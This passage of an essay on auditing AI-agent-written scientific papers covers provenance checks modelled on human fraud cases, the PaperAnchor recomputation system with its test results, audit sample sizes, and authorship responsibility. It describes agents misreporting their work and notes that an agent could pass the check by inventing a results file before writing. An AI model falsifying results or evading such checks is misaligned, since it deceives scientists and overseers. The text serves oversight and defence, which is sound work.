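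1. Keep the original outputs where the agent cannot edit them. Harvard could compare the data from the 2020 networking study with an earlier version because the survey service still had one. For an agent, the computer running the experiments can copy each result to separate storage as soon as it appears.
2. Trace each number to the run that produced it, which the Bell Labs panel could not do for Schön's curves. Descriptions of the work, such as the number of repeats, need the same check.
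3. Compare early and late files, as the bloggers did with the old draft of the deadlines paper. A laboratory can save every version of an agent's paper automatically.
4. Test whether the discrepancies favour the hypothesis, as 12 of the 13 altered grades did. In an agent's paper, a lopsided result does not prove deceit, but it does mean that the corrected result will probably be weaker.
5. After one finding, review all earlier work by that agent, as the committees did with Stapel's publications. This should include papers by other copies of the same model version with similar tools and instructions. *AI and authorship*, which sets out norms for scientific publishing, would make them easier to find by requiring authors to disclose the model, its version, the dates of use and the tasks it performed.

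Rerunning the agent's code on the saved data is a useful extra check. Physicists who could not reproduce Schön's devices could blame their own skill or equipment, but neither can explain a different result from the same code and data. A faulty program can produce the same false result twice, though, so someone still has to read the code.

### Recomputing numbers as the agent writes

Thanh-Huy Nguyen and Ulas Bagci of Northwestern University have automated part of the second step with a system called *PaperAnchor* (2026). For each number an agent adds or changes in a paper, it must supply a recipe, a few lines of code that calculate the number from the raw results. The system reruns the recipes whenever the agent edits the paper and reports any number that does not match.

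If the recipe returns r and the paper prints v with d decimal places, the number passes when |r − v| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ. In one test paper, the researchers had changed a result from 0.75 to 0.80. The recipe returned 0.749682, which differs from 0.80 by about ten times the permitted 0.005, so the number failed and the agent corrected it. The recipe must also read files that existed before the writing session and have not changed since, so an agent cannot pass by making up a new data file. The recipe may not contain the printed number either, which prevents the agent from copying in the answer.

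Nguyen and Bagci planted 138 errors in 24 papers and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 revise each paper in response to a review. They varied only how the check ran:

| Check | Planted errors left per paper | Agent's steps per paper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.08 | 7.1 |
| Available if the agent chose to run it | 2.96 | 6.6 |
| Random refusals of edits, without a check | 2.71 | 16.5 |
| Audit by a larger model at the end | 0.12 | 14.0, plus the auditor's 18.6 |
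| Automatic message after each edit | 0 | 8.7 |
| Automatic refusal of faulty edits | 0 | 19.9 |
| Numbers filled in from the recipes | 0 | 7.8 |

This agent did hardly better with an optional check, which it had to start itself, than with no check. A larger model, Claude Opus 5.5, left none of the planted errors in place even when the check was optional, but it took many more steps.

The automatic check still corrected all 96 errors that made the paper's own method look better, even when the researchers told Sonnet not to weaken the paper's headline results. This is a fairly mild test of motive, since training that rewarded a favourable result could have a stronger effect than one instruction.

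Reviewers are a poor substitute for such a check. When Nguyen and Bagci put five wrong numbers into real papers, more than 90% of AI reviews quoted at least one of them, but the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. An agent that revises its paper to raise the score therefore gains little by correcting its numbers.

PaperAnchor also found most of the errors that agents had made on their own. People recomputed 122 numbers by hand and found 16 errors. PaperAnchor had caught 14 of them, but had also flagged 27 correct numbers. In both misses, the recipe calculated something slightly different from what the sentence described. One recipe counted 14 data series, but two were variants of others, so the correct number was 12.

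The system also doesn't check whether the files it starts with are genuine. It would have passed the averages from the insurance experiment in the 2012 honesty paper, because they followed correctly from the false mileages. An agent that invented a results file before the writing session could pass in the same way, so the original outputs need protection as soon as the experiment starts.

### How many claims to check

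A laboratory with thousands of agent-written claims can check a random sample. If 5 per cent of the claims are unsupported and the check never makes a mistake, the chance of finding at least one unsupported claim in a sample of n is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which reaches 90 per cent with 45 claims.

If all the unsupported claims were misattributed numbers, and the auditor only checked whether each number appears somewhere in the agent's files, the check would catch about a tenth of them. Each claim checked would have only a 0.5 per cent chance of revealing a problem, so the auditor would need to check about 460 claims to have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.995⁴⁶⁰ ≈ 0.90).

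A clean result from the weaker check is also misleading. Even if half of all claims were misattributed, that check would find no problem in a sample of 45 about 10 per cent of the time. A perfect check would find no problem that often only if the unsupported share were as low as 5 per cent.

A better automatic check reduces the work but does not replace a human auditor. Claude Opus 5.5 caught 28 of the 47 misattributed numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had labelled. At that rate, checking about 77 claims would give a 90 per cent chance of catching at least one misattributed number. But it also rejected about 5 per cent of the traceable numbers. In a sample of 77, it would on average raise three or four false alarms and catch two or three real problems, so a person would have to examine every number it flagged.

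These calculations assume that the claims come from the whole collection. Errors may cluster in particular papers, so 45 claims from one paper are weak evidence about the others.

### Whether "fraud" is the right word

The word "fraud" implies intent, so one can object that it does not apply to an agent that prints the score from the wrong run. The American misconduct rule supports this objection, because a finding of misconduct requires at least recklessness, which a wrong number alone does not establish.

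Doubt about an agent's intent is a good reason to avoid the word "fabrication", but detection does not require proof of intent. The Bell Labs panel could show that Schön's curves matched without knowing what he intended. Similarly, tracing an agent's number to its source exposes both lies and mix-ups.

Intent matters more after a false result has been discovered. Alfaqeeh and colleagues argue that fabrication calls for sanctions and misattribution for better record-keeping, such as inserting numbers directly from results files instead of retyping them. Intent also affects how long a check will keep working. An agent that tries to get around the check is harder to catch than one that mislabels results by accident, so laboratories should protect the original outputs even if most errors are accidental.

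### Who answers for an agent's paper

The scientist who uses an agent should answer for its paper. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, compare an agent to a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a shop. The child caused the damage but is not morally responsible for it, while a parent who should have been watching may be. They argue that current agents also act without moral understanding, so scientists must oversee the agent, disclose what it did and answer questions about the research. *AI and authorship* also makes human authors "solely accountable" for everything they submit, and requires them to verify the data and code.

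A scientist who only reads and approves a finished paper may not have done enough to qualify as an author. Resnik and colleagues say people should take a substantial part in the research from the beginning. If they have not, they could still audit the data, reproduce some of the work or propose another interpretation of the results.

Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, agrees that AI systems cannot answer for papers but argues that science does not require this of every author. One of his proposals is to hold authors responsible only for their own intellectual contribution. The Bell Labs panel similarly did not require Schön's co-authors to answer for the whole of a joint paper. This division works if a person is responsible for each part. If an agent did the experiments, nobody is responsible for them unless the scientist who used it accepts responsibility.

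In the United States, that scientist could also face a misconduct finding. The federal rule covers all research funded by the National Institutes of Health, according to Bloomberg Law's *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings*. Someone who knows that agents often report work they never did, and submits an agent's paper without checking it, could arguably meet the rule's definition of recklessness. If an error got through despite checking, a record of which claims the scientist checked, and against which files, would be evidence of care.
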